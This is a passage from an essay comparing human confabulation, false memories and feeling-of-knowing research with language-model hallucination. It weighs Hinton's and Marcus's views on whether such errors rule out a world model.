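People also invent reasons for their choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly switched the photographs, handed them the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

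These experiments weaken Marcus's objection but don't remove it, because a model can invent something in answer to a neutral question. Loftus and Pickrell's participants were told that a relative had described the event, and they had several chances to imagine it. But as far as Marcus's account shows, nobody had suggested a chicken called Henrietta to ChatGPT.

One likely reason for the difference is source monitoring, the ability to judge where a memory came from. People can often tell whether they saw something happen, read about it or only imagined it. Ordinary training changes a model's weights without recording in them which document caused each change, so the model has little evidence of where it learned a fact. De Boer and colleagues compare this with the impaired source monitoring of patients, and note that tools that search for documents can partly compensate by citing them.

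Source monitoring also fails in healthy people. Roediger and McDermott's participants said they remembered hearing words that nobody had read out. Children who are made to invent answers about an event may later remember those answers as true. Atmakuru and Goyal found something similar in models, which learned false statements from their own reasoning. But people, unlike language models, have a system for tracking the sources of their memories that usually works.

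### Knowing that one doesn't know

People also have some sense of whether they know a thing even when they can't recall it. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, he asked whether they thought they would recognise the answer, and their predictions were better than chance. This sense lets someone say "I don't know" instead of searching for a plausible answer.

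De Boer and colleagues write that language models lack built-in monitoring of this kind, although they grant that GPT-4 and GPT-5 show "some rudimentary self-monitoring" that depends heavily on the prompt. But Gemma and Claude have internal features for unfamiliar names, so part of the monitoring is in the network itself.

The human sense also relies partly on familiarity, and can fail for the same reason. In experiments that Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter published in 1992, people practised unfamiliar arithmetic problems and had to decide very quickly each time whether they could recall the answer or would need to calculate it. When a familiar pair of numbers appeared with a different operation, people tended to think they could recall the answer, although they had never seen that problem. Claude's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper looks like the same kind of mistake, since the name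 was familiar but Claude could not retrieve the fact.

People and models differ mainly in how well their sense of what they know controls what they say. Most healthy adults who can't think of a book on a subject will admit it. GPT-4 invented many of its references, even though it could often identify the invented ones afterwards. Post-training that rewards guessing may explain part of this. If so, the comparison reflects what developers have rewarded as well as what models can detect about their own knowledge.

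### The same errors from different systems

Hinton's argument is a good defence because it shows that confabulation does not rule out a world model. People have world models by any reasonable definition, including Marcus's, yet they misremember canoes as boats, recall the word "sleep" from a list that did not include it and, in rare cases, describe whole days that never happened. Marcus could answer that language models invent far more, and more freely, than healthy people do. That is a fair point about reliability, but a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who invents a day at work still knows what work is. The models' higher rate of invention may instead reflect weaker checking or stronger incentives to guess.

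The argument supports Hinton's view only that far, because the similarity search also adds "sleep" to the list. Its vectors capture which meanings are related, but the search only measures how close they are and doesn't work out anything about sleep. Human-like memory effects might also come from human writing. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that GPT-J learned its effects from the statistics of its training text, and that they did not follow automatically from its architecture. Someone who knew only that a system had accepted "sleep" could not tell whether it was a person with experience of sleeping or a program that stored a few hundred numbers for each word.
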